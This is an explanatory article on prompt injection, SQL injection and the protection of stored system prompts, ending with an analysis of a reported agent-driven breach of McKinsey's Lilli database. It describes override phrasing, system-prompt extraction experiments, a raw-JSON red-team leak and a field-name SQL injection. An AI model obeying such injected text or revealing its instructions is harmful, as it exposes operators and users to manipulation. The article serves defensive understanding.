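# Prompt injection, write access and the protection of stored system prompts

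## What a stored system prompt is, and how reading one differs from changing one

A system prompt is the instructions that an AI assistant's operator sends to the language model, the program that generates the assistant's text, before the user's message. It gives the assistant a role, a tone, a list of things to refuse and, if the assistant can take actions, descriptions of the tools it may use. Users usually don't see it. Many platforms store the prompt in a database row, a file or a configuration entry, called the prompt record, and load it each time a user sends a message. Anyone who can change this record can change how the assistant behaves for all its users, without modifying the model or the surrounding code.

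### The path of one request

When a customer asks an online shop's support assistant about a late parcel, the application fetches the assistant's prompt record, then searches the shop's help documents for passages that resemble the question. It may add memory (notes from the customer's earlier conversations) and the definitions of tools, such as one that looks up an order. It combines all of this with the customer's message and sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it returns a tool request, the application runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer text back to the model.

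Labels mark whether text came from the operator, the user or a tool. But Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are conventions, and the model has to infer which text carries authority. Unless somebody has built a check, nothing compares the fetched system prompt with the wording the operator approved.

An operator could write the prompt into the program code instead, but every change of wording would then need a new release, and the support or product staff who know what the assistant should say would need a developer each time. With a database, someone edits a text field on an administration page and the next conversation loads the new text. A database also suits platforms with many assistants or customer companies, because one program can serve them all and load a different row for each. Prompts can also be stored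 in files. Cyera's *LangDrained* describes how LangChain, a widely used open-source framework for building such applications, lets developers with large prompt libraries keep their templates in external files. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected commercial prompts for *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, and some ran to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with tool definitions, decision steps and safety rules mixed together.

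### Three attacks by name

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues define a successful injection as one where the model completes the attacker's task instead of the different task set by the system prompt. The attacker's task need not be harmful. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives an example adapted from the data scientist Riley Goodside, in which a user tells a translation app to ignore its directions and output a joke phrase, and the app does so. This injection is direct because the attacker types it into the app. An injection is indirect if the text reaches the model through a web page, an email, a document or a tool result.

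Stored prompt injection is indirect prompt injection in which the text is kept in a database, a memory or a file until a model reads it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* gives the example of an app that answers questions about people's favourite books. Instead of a title, one user enters an instruction to name *The Divine Comedy* as everybody's favourite, and the app then gives that answer about other people.

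Database injection happens when a database executes input as part of a command instead of treating it as data. The most common form is SQL injection, named after the language most databases use for commands. For example, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a shop's search box, the application pastes it into its own query, and the database runs the visitor's command along with the shop's.

These names describe how an attacker gets in but not what the attack achieves, so it helps to sort attacks by outcome as well. An SQL injection may only return rows, or it may also change them. A prompt injection usually affects one conversation, but it could cause a lasting change if the assistant has a database tool with permission to update rows.

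### Reading, overriding and writing

| | Read access | Override | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Knowledge of the prompt record's text | A model that disregards its system prompt in one conversation | Control of the instructions that later conversations load |
| What the attacker needs | A way to make the model repeat its prompt, or a page or query that returns the record | Text that reaches the model in that conversation | A route to the store that permits changes, such as an injectable query, a stolen administrator login or a tool with update rights |
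| Whom it affects | The operator, who loses confidentiality; no user's answers change | The person in that conversation, often the attacker alone | Everyone whose conversation loads the record |
| How long it lasts | Until the operator changes the prompt in substance | Until the conversation ends | Until somebody notices and restores the text |
| What trace may remain | A chat transcript, or an entry in a web or database log | A chat transcript | The altered text, a new modification time, and an audit log or version history if the operator keeps one |

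A hypothetical example shows how widely these outcomes differ. Suppose the shop's assistant holds 10,000 conversations a day, and each one loads the same prompt record afresh.

On Monday an attacker obtains the text of the stored system prompt. He learns the name of the refund tool and that the assistant may approve refunds below a certain sum without a receipt. The assistant's answers to customers do not change that day.

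If a user talks the assistant out of its refund rule, he affects only one conversation in 10,000. He could open fifty more, but other users' conversations would still be unaffected.

On Wednesday the attacker gains write access and adds a sentence that tells customers to confirm their card details at an address he controls. The sentence then affects all 10,000 conversations a day, or 30,000 if the operator takes three days to notice. A patient attacker would target fewer customers, such as those who mention refunds. If they make up 3 per cent of the total, the sentence affects 300 conversations a day, and a reviewer who reads twenty random transcripts has a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing none of them. The operator can restore the prompt with one edit, but that doesn't help customers who have already entered their card numbers. These risks are why we look closely at Lilli, the internal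 assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, where a database flaw reportedly gave access to the system prompts.

Stored prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of the three columns. NVIDIA observes that an ordinary injection mostly affects the user who typed it, while text in a shared document store can reach any user whose question retrieves it. If an attacker plants an instruction in a help page that the application retrieves in 2 per cent of conversations, 200 customers a day are exposed to it for as long as the page stays there. Its reach is therefore closer to that of write access than to that of a single override. However, the model sees the planted text only when the search selects it, whereas a changed prompt record is present in every conversation. The planted text also arrives as retrieved material, which a well-trained model ought to rank below the operator's system prompt, where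 the changed record would appear.

### What read access is worth to an attacker

Reading a stored system prompt sometimes requires no prompt injection. Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface, lets administrators set a system prompt for each model. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2741* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, reports that any ordinary logged-in user could see those prompts because the application included them when it returned the list of available models. The entry's severity score rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none, meaning that the flaw let users read the prompts but not change them.

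Where no such flaw exists, an attacker can try to get the system prompt from the model itself. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code into the system prompt of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code, and 296 did. The researchers conclude only that each of those models ranked a user's request above its system prompt at least once. The code was meaningless, so the result doesn't prove that the models would reveal a real password as easily. Even so, a failure rate this high gives little reason to trust a system prompt to keep secrets.

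OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, drew that conclusion before the audit. According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an operator should regard the system prompt neither as a secret nor as a security control. Passwords and database connection strings do not belong in it. Rules about who may do what belong in ordinary code, which checks them the same way every time. For an operator who follows both pieces of advice, disclosure of the wording is a minor loss, and attackers can work out many of the guardrails anyway by watching what the assistant refuses. (The entry also warns that prompt injections "can alter the system prompt". In context this means override: the model stops obeying the prompt, and the stored text stays as it was.)

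Other work treats the leaked wording as more important. IBM notes that an attacker can use it as a template, because a model complies more readily with text that resembles its own system prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that prompts extracted from working products, including the coding assistant Cursor and the search service Perplexity, contain defence rules, such as the scope of content filters, that an attacker could study to plan a way around them. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites a disclosed flaw in Windsurf, an AI coding tool, where attackers could use the logic in a leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected page-reading tool and steal configuration files.

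Li and colleagues tried to measure how much an extracted system prompt helps an attacker carry out an injection. They took 150 system prompts for a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, extracted each prompt by several methods, and then attempted a harmless injection, which counted as successful if the chatbot printed a fixed phrase. The injection worked 13.33 per cent of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67 per cent of the time with the prompt that their own method had extracted.

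The gap of 63 points overstates what the leak contributed, because the two attacks also differed in wording. The first told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The second asked for the phrase as an acknowledgement that the model had received the text that followed, which was the extracted prompt. One of the rival extraction methods recovered an average of only 0.34 per cent of the prompts' structural keywords, yet pasting in its output still raised success to 40.67 per cent. About 27 of the 63 points therefore came with a nearly useless extraction. The other 36 are a better guide to the value of accurate text, but still a rough one, because success did not rise steadily with accuracy. A method that recovered about 10 per cent of the keywords led to more successful injections than one that recovered about 20 per cent. A leaked prompt probably does help an attacker, but the experiment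 does not show how much it would help against a newer model or with a harmful task.

OWASP's own entry on leaked system prompts includes a scenario in which an attacker extracts a prompt and then uses injection to get past its prohibitions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition of the list renames the entry "Hidden Context Exposure", extends it to tool definitions and retrieved policy text, and treats exposure as an amplifier of other attacks. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a case in which no password leaks and no rule fails, but the attacker learns the names and parameters of the tools and so has specific targets for the next attempt. An operator can take passwords out of the prompt, but the tool definitions have to stay in the model's input because the model cannot call a tool without them. Reading that input will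 therefore always be of some value to an attacker, which is a reason to follow OWASP's advice and plan as though the attacker has already read all of it.

Keeping controls out of a system prompt reduces the harm an attacker can do by reading, overriding or rewriting it. OWASP mentions a bank whose chatbot has a transaction limit of $5,000 a day in its system prompt. If the limit exists only there, someone who reads the prompt learns the limit, someone who overrides the prompt may lift the limit once, and someone who can rewrite the prompt can lift it for every customer. If the payment system enforces the limit, none of them can change it, although a rewritten prompt could still make the chatbot give customers false advice or a fraudulent link. Keeping the prompt secret offers no comparable protection. *Just Ask* notes that anyone can recover the prompts of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, two open-source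 coding assistants, from their published source code. Reading these prompts reveals nothing that isn't already public, but a malicious change to a running copy would do as much damage as a change to a secret prompt.

### A disclosure without the system prompt

In a red-team exercise, security testers attack a client's system on the client's behalf. One such exercise shows how much can leak while the system prompt stays hidden. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes more than two hundred attempts by testers from the security company Quarkslab to attack the pre-production version of a customer's support assistant. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant, in various disguises, to talk about itself, and all failed.

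The testers then switched from asking for information to asking for answers as raw JSON, a structured notation that programs use to exchange data. The first such request also failed, but attempt 131 produced a result. The assistant never revealed its system prompt, but it eventually revealed the names of its internal agents, its tool calls with their arguments, retrieved documents with their metadata, the output of its safety classifier and internal procedures for support staff.

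According to El Yadini, a guardrail in the system prompt applies to the question, and these questions looked innocent. Nothing checked the answer before it was sent, so he recommends filtering the output. To protect confidentiality, he demonstrates the attack on a rebuilt system, a fictional health insurer's assistant running on GPT-4.1 mini, and he cautions that the rebuild shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeds. The attacker still gains only read access. The leak would matter for write access if one of the exposed tools could update the database that holds the prompt record, because the attacker would then know the tool's name and arguments.

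### The three links

An attacker who wants to change an assistant's answers through its stored system prompt has to complete three steps, and each step raises a question to ask about a case report or an experiment.

The Open WebUI flaw and the Quarkslab exercise are both serious, but neither provides evidence that hostile input led to a write. A report that an attacker "accessed" a database doesn't establish this either, unless it is clear that the access included permission to change rows.

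A write to a database changes the stored system prompt only if it reaches the record that holds the prompt. An account that can change one table may have no rights over another. In NVIDIA's book example, the app invites users to fill in a form, so hostile input can be stored. But that input is saved among the documents the app retrieves, and the operator's instructions stay intact.

Changing the stored record may not change the assistant's behaviour. The application may keep using an older copy held in memory, or the model may not follow the new text. Showing that behaviour changed requires comparing the assistant's replies to the same questions before and after the change, in conversations in which the attacker takes no part.

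## Why database injection has a general remedy and prompt injection does not

Hostile input can alter a database through a query, or through a language model that has permission to run one. Developers can protect the values in a query with parameterised queries, which work however the attacker words the input. Language models have no equivalent, and researchers disagree about whether better training or a different architecture could provide one.

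### How a parameterised query works

SQL injection works because the application joins the visitor's text to its own command ("find the pages whose title is", for example) and sends the database a single string. PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database, and the *Overview* of its protocol explains that in the simple version the server parses such a string and executes it immediately. If the visitor's text contains a quotation mark that ends the title early, the server reads the rest as more SQL, because nothing in the string shows that the visitor wrote that part.

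PostgreSQL's extended protocol, which supports parameterised queries, separates the work into steps:

1. In the parse step, the application sends the command with a placeholder where the title will go. The server works out which table and columns the command uses and what it does with them, and keeps the result as a "prepared statement".
2. In the bind step, the application sends the visitor's text separately, and the server puts it in the placeholder's position as a value.
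3. In the execute step, the server runs the completed statement.

The server has finished parsing by the time the visitor's text arrives. If the text contains a fragment of SQL, the database looks for a page with that text as its title and probably finds none. The server doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

This protection covers values but not identifiers, the names of tables and columns. The server needs those names in the parse step because it can't analyse a command without knowing what the command refers to. PostgreSQL's documentation describes the same limit for variables in its procedural language, which can insert data values but can't change which database objects a command uses.

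Suppose an administration page lets staff sort prompt records by name or by date. The sort column is part of the SQL command's structure, so copying it directly from the web request allows injection even if every value has a placeholder. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends checking such input against a list of permitted names. The application compares the request with "name" and "date", inserts its own copy of the matching word, and rejects anything else. According to D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, Lilli reportedly parameterised values but joined field names from the request into its SQL.

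Parameterised queries also don't check whether a user is allowed to change a record. An update command might take a record number and new text as its values. If an attacker supplies the number of a prompt record, and the application doesn't check their permissions, the database will replace the prompt without any SQL injection. OWASP warns that attackers can swap one legal value for another in this way, and advises operators to give each database account only the rights it needs.

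Parameterised queries also don't make stored text safe for a model to read. They save a sentence addressed to a language model unchanged, just as they would a customer's name. They also offer little help if the model writes the whole command. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes applications where a model turns a visitor's request into SQL and the application executes it. The visitor can influence the command's structure because the model composes it after reading the request.

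### Why a model has no parse step

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. It first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same whether the token came from the operator's system prompt or from a stranger's email. Later stages take account of position and context, including the role labels, but the model learned these conventions in training. No part of the system fixes the operator's instructions first and then treats the email only as data.

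*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. As in SQL injection, data has become an instruction. A database can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from instructions. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no such separation built in. Developers can train it to prefer the operator's instructions or mark which passages are data, but neither method changes how the underlying technology works. He concludes that there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and that developers who expect an equivalent fix will build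 unsafe systems.

One reply is that a learned convention could still become very reliable. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports some evidence for this. In its experiment, agents had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Standard injections succeeded 26 per cent of the time against one model and 0 to 2 per cent of the time against the others. If further training kept pushing these rates down, the lack of a formal boundary might matter little in practice.

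The rest of their experiment weakens that hope. When the hidden text also imitated the style of a more trusted role, the attack's success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. The researchers found in the models' internal activity that text written in the style of a role was represented as belonging to that role, even when it was labelled differently. They argue that the models had mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track where text came from. The result shows that a model can score almost perfectly on known attacks and remain vulnerable to a new one. The tests used models from the GPT-5 generation and earlier, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

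### What a different architecture could change

The case for architecture is stronger, and a proof that at first seems to favour the NCSC supports it. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) consider a model that must decide whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. They require these decisions to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. They argue that no defence inside a model can guarantee this if trusted and untrusted text pass through the same computation.

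Part of the argument concerns how well anything could tell the two kinds of text apart from the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.98, even a perfect classifier would mislabel 1 per cent of cases. An attacker could do much better than 1 per cent, because he can choose text from the region of overlap.

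The initial embeddings of operators' and strangers' text certainly overlap, because both groups use the same words. Pant and colleagues assume that overlap persists in the later stages, where the model has already processed the role markers. Experiments by Ye and colleagues make this assumption plausible for the models they tested, but can't show that it will hold for every future model. The result also rules out only a perfect guarantee, so a model without one might still fail only very rarely.

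Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude some designs from their proof. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or block untrusted text from the parts of the computation that control its actions. Alternatively, a program outside the model could decide whether to allow a tool call. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise lists typed regions of input and attention mechanisms that track provenance as research directions, but cautions that labels are useful only if they affect the model's behaviour.

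Even with a strict separation, an assistant has to let a help page influence its answer, or there is no point in reading the page. A database, by contrast, can search for a title without understanding it. A barrier might stop the page from triggering a database update, but a false refund policy on the page could still reach the customer. Architecture could therefore do more to protect prompt records than to protect answers. David C himself recommends using ordinary, deterministic code to limit what a model can do, so he and the optimists disagree more about whether the model itself will ever be trustworthy than about what to build now.

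### The confused deputy

The NCSC post suggests treating prompt injection as a case of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it because its own permission allowed it to.

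Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. He also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. An added permission can make an AI assistant dangerous too. Suppose a support assistant reads a customer's email and mistakes a sentence in it for an instruction. If the assistant can only answer questions, the result is a bad answer. If its operator later adds a database tool whose account can update the prompt table, the same mistake could change the instructions for every user. The attacker doesn't need a database account, because the assistant makes the change through the tool's account.

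Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for his own output file. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Similarly, while an assistant handles a customer's email, the application could give it access to that customer's order but not to prompt records.

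This is consistent with David C's view that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", because the model is as easy to confuse as before but can do less damage when confused. Capabilities help less when an agent's job involves both reading strangers' text and editing prompts, since it then legitimately holds both kinds of access. That case calls for a rule about how reading such text affects the agent's right to write. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused-deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted input may influence.

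### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

The classic rules of this kind come from research on military computers. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) aimed to prevent "compromise", defined as unauthorised access to information. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE Corporation, 1977) dealt with improper changes. Both models assign a level to every process and every file. The level reflects the harm that disclosure would cause in Bell and LaPadula's model, and the harm that sabotage would cause in Biba's.

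| | Bell and LaPadula | Biba's strict integrity policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A process may read data at or below its own secrecy level | A process may read data at or above its own integrity level |
| Writing | A process may write to data at or above its own secrecy level | A process may write to data at or below its own integrity level |
| What the rules prevent | Secrets reach people without clearance | Untrusted data reaches trusted records |
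| The matching threat to a prompt record | Somebody reads it | Somebody changes it |

Biba's rules reverse the secrecy rules, and an operator who applies only the secrecy rules could leave a prompt record open to tampering. Suppose the record is secret and a visitor has the lowest clearance. Under the secrecy rules, the visitor may not read the record but may write to it, because writing moves information only upwards. He could therefore replace the whole prompt without seeing it.

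MITRE's report illustrates the opposite combination with a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on its accuracy in an emergency. The data therefore needs little secrecy but high integrity, and no single level can express both. The published system prompt of an open-source coding assistant has the same needs.

The models are not fully symmetric. Purdue's *CS590U Access Control* lecture notes point out that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can write bad data without reading any. An agent that has seen only trusted material may still write a faulty system prompt, so integrity always requires some trust in the program that writes the data.

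### An agent reads a web page

Under Biba's strict policy, a trusted agent may not open an untrusted web page at all. His low-water-mark policy allows it to read the page but lowers the agent's integrity level afterwards:

new level = min(old level, level of the data it read).

Suppose a platform assigns level 3 to text the operator has approved, level 2 to help pages written by staff, and level 1 to anything from the public. An agent that helps staff maintain prompt records starts at level 3. It reads a prompt record, also at level 3, so it stays at that level and may edit the record. It then looks up a product on a public web page and drops to level 1. If the page contains an instruction to change the system prompt, the agent may well attempt the edit, but the platform refuses it whether or not the model detects the attack, because a level 1 process can't write to a level 3 record.

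The agent might save the instruction in a note for another agent, but it can only write that note at level 1, so any agent that reads it also drops to level 1. It also cannot ask a more trusted agent to make the edit, because Biba's policy forbids a process from calling on one above its own level.

David C endorses a plain-language version of this rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. He takes it from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba's rules to agents in the same way. Biba's rules also cover database injection. A web process that has read a visitor's search text would be at level 1, so a flaw in its SQL could not give the visitor control of a level 3 prompt record. An ordinary database role keeps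 its permissions whatever the process has read, but an operator can approximate the rule with a role that cannot change the prompt table.

### What the theory proves, and what it costs

Biba proves that the policy blocks every indirect route, however long. He defines a transfer path as a chain in which a process reads one object and writes to another, a second process reads that object and writes to a third, and so on. After each read, the process's level is no higher than that of the object it read, and it can write only to objects at or below its own level. Levels therefore never rise along the chain. A path from the web page to the prompt record would have to rise from level 1 to level 3, so no such path exists, and the page's text can't reach the record.

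The proof depends on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access and that attackers can't alter. It also depends on correct levels. If an administrator copies text from a web page into a file and labels it level 3, the monitor will treat it as trusted.

Biba wrote that the low-water-mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a process can lose access to files it needs and can't recover without restarting. Restarting an AI agent is easier, since the operator can open a new conversation without the web page in it, but the agent then loses whatever it learned from the page. If it saved a summary, the summary has to keep the page's low level, or the attacker could use it to get around the rule. *ClawMMU* (2026), which applies the low-water-mark policy to agent memory, identifies two complications that earlier systems did not face: an untrusted model produces the new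 data, and saved checkpoints can restore an old state.

Labels are also hard to apply precisely. According to *Kairos* (2026), tracking individual values through a language model remains an open problem. A system that labels the agent's whole context instead will mark much of the agent's output as untrusted, including parts that the web page didn't influence. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a severe case, in which an agent operates a computer through a screen that shows trusted buttons alongside strangers' comments. If the agent treated the whole screen as untrusted, it could do nothing useful.

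*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a partial workaround. A sub-agent reads the untrusted text and returns a sealed result, which the main agent can pass on without opening and so keep its level. This works for forwarding a message, but if the main agent has to base a decision on the contents, it must open the result and accept the lower level.

For prompt records, how much the rule restricts an agent depends on the agent's job. A customer-service assistant reads strangers' messages but has no need to edit its own system prompt, so the rule does not hinder it. An agent that reads complaints and rewrites the prompt in response could not save its changes unless somebody had the authority to raise the level of those changes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes requiring at least two independent parties to support such a promotion. A platform could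 instead ask a member of staff to approve each new wording, but its safety would then depend on that person spotting any sentence an attacker had slipped in.

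## The McKinsey Lilli case: a database flaw that reached system prompts

On 9 March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into the production database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, and that Lilli's system prompts were stored there. The agent got in by database injection, not prompt injection, so the attack did not depend on a model following a hostile instruction. McKinsey has confirmed that a vulnerability existed. It is much less certain that anyone could have used it to change a system prompt, although many accounts treat this as established.

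### Lilli and the agent that attacked it

The main source for the attack is CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. It describes Lilli as a chat and document-search system that McKinsey launched in 2023. More than 70 per cent of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees use Lilli, sending it over 500,000 prompts a month.

In early 2025, Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told the technology news site The Stack how Lilli answers a question. It searches a store of passages from the firm's documents, re-ranks the results and checks their relevance. A language model then writes an answer that cites the documents. If someone rewrote the system prompt, consultants might still see genuine citations under a distorted answer.

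CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. Price set the direction of the attack, although he advertises it as having no human in the loop. He told The Stack that he had asked a model to find high-profile organisations that had public rules for reporting security flaws and met a few other criteria, and that the model picked McKinsey. The run cost about $20 in model usage.

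### How the agent got in

On 28 February the agent found the public documentation of Lilli's API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, addresses that each accept one kind of request. Twenty-two of them did not require a login, and one of these saved users' search queries to the database.

Requests to this endpoint arrived as JSON, in which every value has a field name. A search for "ceramics market", for example, might arrive as a field called "query" with that phrase as its value. CodeWall reports that Lilli parameterised the values but copied the field names straight into its SQL. Parameterising doesn't protect column names, and Lilli evidently didn't check the field names against a permitted list.

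The agent noticed the flaw when the database's error messages repeated its field names word for word. It made fifteen further attempts, each revealing a little more about the structure of the command, until production data came back. It then combined the injection with a second flaw, an endpoint that returned records without checking whether the requester was allowed to see them. This let it read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall documented 27 findings in all.

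Outside analysts consider this account plausible. D'Angelo points to a similar flaw in Payload CMS, a content-management system. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst who had no part in the test and no access to McKinsey's systems, explains in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) that most security tools try hostile values but ignore field names, so many assessments could miss this kind of flaw. ZAP, a widely used free scanner, found nothing when CodeWall ran it against Lilli.

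Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had also missed the flaw for more than two years. The endpoint may not have been public for that long. In the Hacker News thread about the post, *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that at least a year earlier Lilli could be reached only through the company's private network. Nobody has confirmed this.

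### What the figures count

CodeWall divided its findings between two headings, and the division matters for the system prompts.

| Material | CodeWall's figure | Heading in its post |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | What Was Inside |
| Files | 728,000 | What Was Inside |
| User accounts | 57,000 | What Was Inside |
| AI assistants and workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | What Was Inside |
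| System prompts and model configurations | 95, across 12 model types | Beyond the Database |
| Document passages for retrieval | 3.68 million | Beyond the Database |
| Files and agent messages sent through outside AI services | 1.1 million and 217,000 | Beyond the Database |

Kiledjian objects that CodeWall published no screenshots, file hashes or attack strings to support these numbers. He argues that the post does not distinguish between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. A figure such as 46.5 million might be the number of messages the agent retrieved, or only the number of rows in a table.

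The figure of 46.5 million messages is more likely to be a row count, since copying that many in two hours would mean about 6,500 a second, while a database can return the total as a single number. CodeWall also states that it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope. It words its publicity less carefully. CodeWall's *Research & News* (2026), the index of its posts, advertises the McKinsey article with the line "What it extracted was worse than we expected."

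Access to the files is similarly in doubt. CodeWall lists 728,000 of them and mentions direct download addresses, but doesn't report downloading any. The Financial Times describes the claim as being about a list of file names, and quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk".

Kiledjian also questions the speed of the attack. In a blind SQL injection, the attacker can't see the query's results and has to infer them from how the application reacts, often one yes-or-no answer at a time. Fifteen such answers can distinguish 32,768 possibilities (2¹⁵), or only about two characters of text, so the error messages must have revealed much more. CodeWall says they did, and that the agent used the fifteen attempts to learn the structure of the command, not to copy the data. Kiledjian accepts that this is plausible but finds too little technical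 detail to support a claim of full read and write access within two hours.

### McKinsey's response

CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's head of security acknowledged the report and asked for detailed evidence. That day McKinsey also closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the API documentation. CodeWall published its post a week later.

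McKinsey (2026) responded in a statement on its website on 11 March. It said that a security researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability "related to" Lilli and that it had fixed the issue within hours. It added that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

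This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall, because, as Kiledjian observes, CodeWall emphasised what was reachable while McKinsey addressed what was accessed. If the agent counted the chat messages and opened only a few rows about employees, it could have shown that the messages were exposed without reading anything about a client. But a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the records the investigators had, which McKinsey has not described. Kiledjian also considers the nine days between discovery and publication a short time to complete a forensic review, look for related flaws and rule out earlier intruders.

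McKinsey's statement covers only client data. The company did not mention employees' accounts, the system prompts or write access, so it neither confirmed nor denied CodeWall's most serious claim. The statement also does not answer two questions that *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an article from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, advises organisations to ask after a breach: whether anyone altered the model's behaviour, and whether they need to recheck its past answers.

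### What CodeWall showed about the prompts

In the "Beyond the Database" section of its post, CodeWall reports that the agent found "95 configs across 12 model types" in the wider attack surface. This figure covers both system prompts and model configurations, including details of fine-tuned models and how McKinsey had deployed them. CodeWall does not say how many of the 95 were system prompts.

Later in its report, CodeWall says Lilli's system prompts were stored in the same database that the agent had entered. It says an attacker with write access through the same injection "could have rewritten those prompts" with one UPDATE, the SQL command that changes existing rows. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed a prompt, and it reports no test of whether changing one would have affected Lilli's answers.

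All 95 configurations may have been in the production database, but the post doesn't establish this. The "Beyond the Database" heading doesn't prove that they were stored elsewhere, because the same list includes the document passages, which CodeWall describes as being in a database, and the search histories, which the agent reached partly through the SQL injection.

Readers can also infer only so much from the post's wording. A Hacker News commenter who identified himself as CodeWall's founder said that a language model wrote most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings, while he wrote the introduction and closing summary. The use of "configs" in one place and "system prompts" in another could therefore be an accident of generated text rather than a deliberate distinction, and outsiders can't check without the agent's original findings.

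### How 95 configurations became "95 writable system prompts"

Several later accounts combined the two passages. Infobae's *Un agente de IA hackeó en dos horas la base de datos* (2026), published on 13 March, listed 95 system instructions that controlled Lilli's behaviour. Four days later, the networking-software company Traefik put the stronger version in the full title of *The McKinsey Breach Was SQL Injection* (2026), which continues "The Real Threat Was 95 Writable System Prompts." Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, used the same phrase in a comment that The Stack quoted.

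Wharton also wrote that the database "reportedly" held 95 writable system prompts. By April, DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) reported that the agent had found "all 95 of those prompts" in the production database. It also attributed to CodeWall the claim that Lilli's prompts had no access restrictions beyond the authentication the agent had bypassed, but CodeWall's post contains only a general remark that prompts rarely have access controls.

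These retellings described a mixed set of prompts and configurations as 95 prompts, assumed that all of them were in the database, and replaced "could have rewritten" with a plain statement that they were writable. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they all trace back to CodeWall's claim.

Other outlets were more careful. The Financial Times kept CodeWall's wording, which referred to prompts and model configurations, and attributed it to CodeWall. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* discussed the risk of rewritten prompts without giving a number. *Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, describes the case with "reportedly" and "allegedly".

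### Whether the flaw could have changed a prompt

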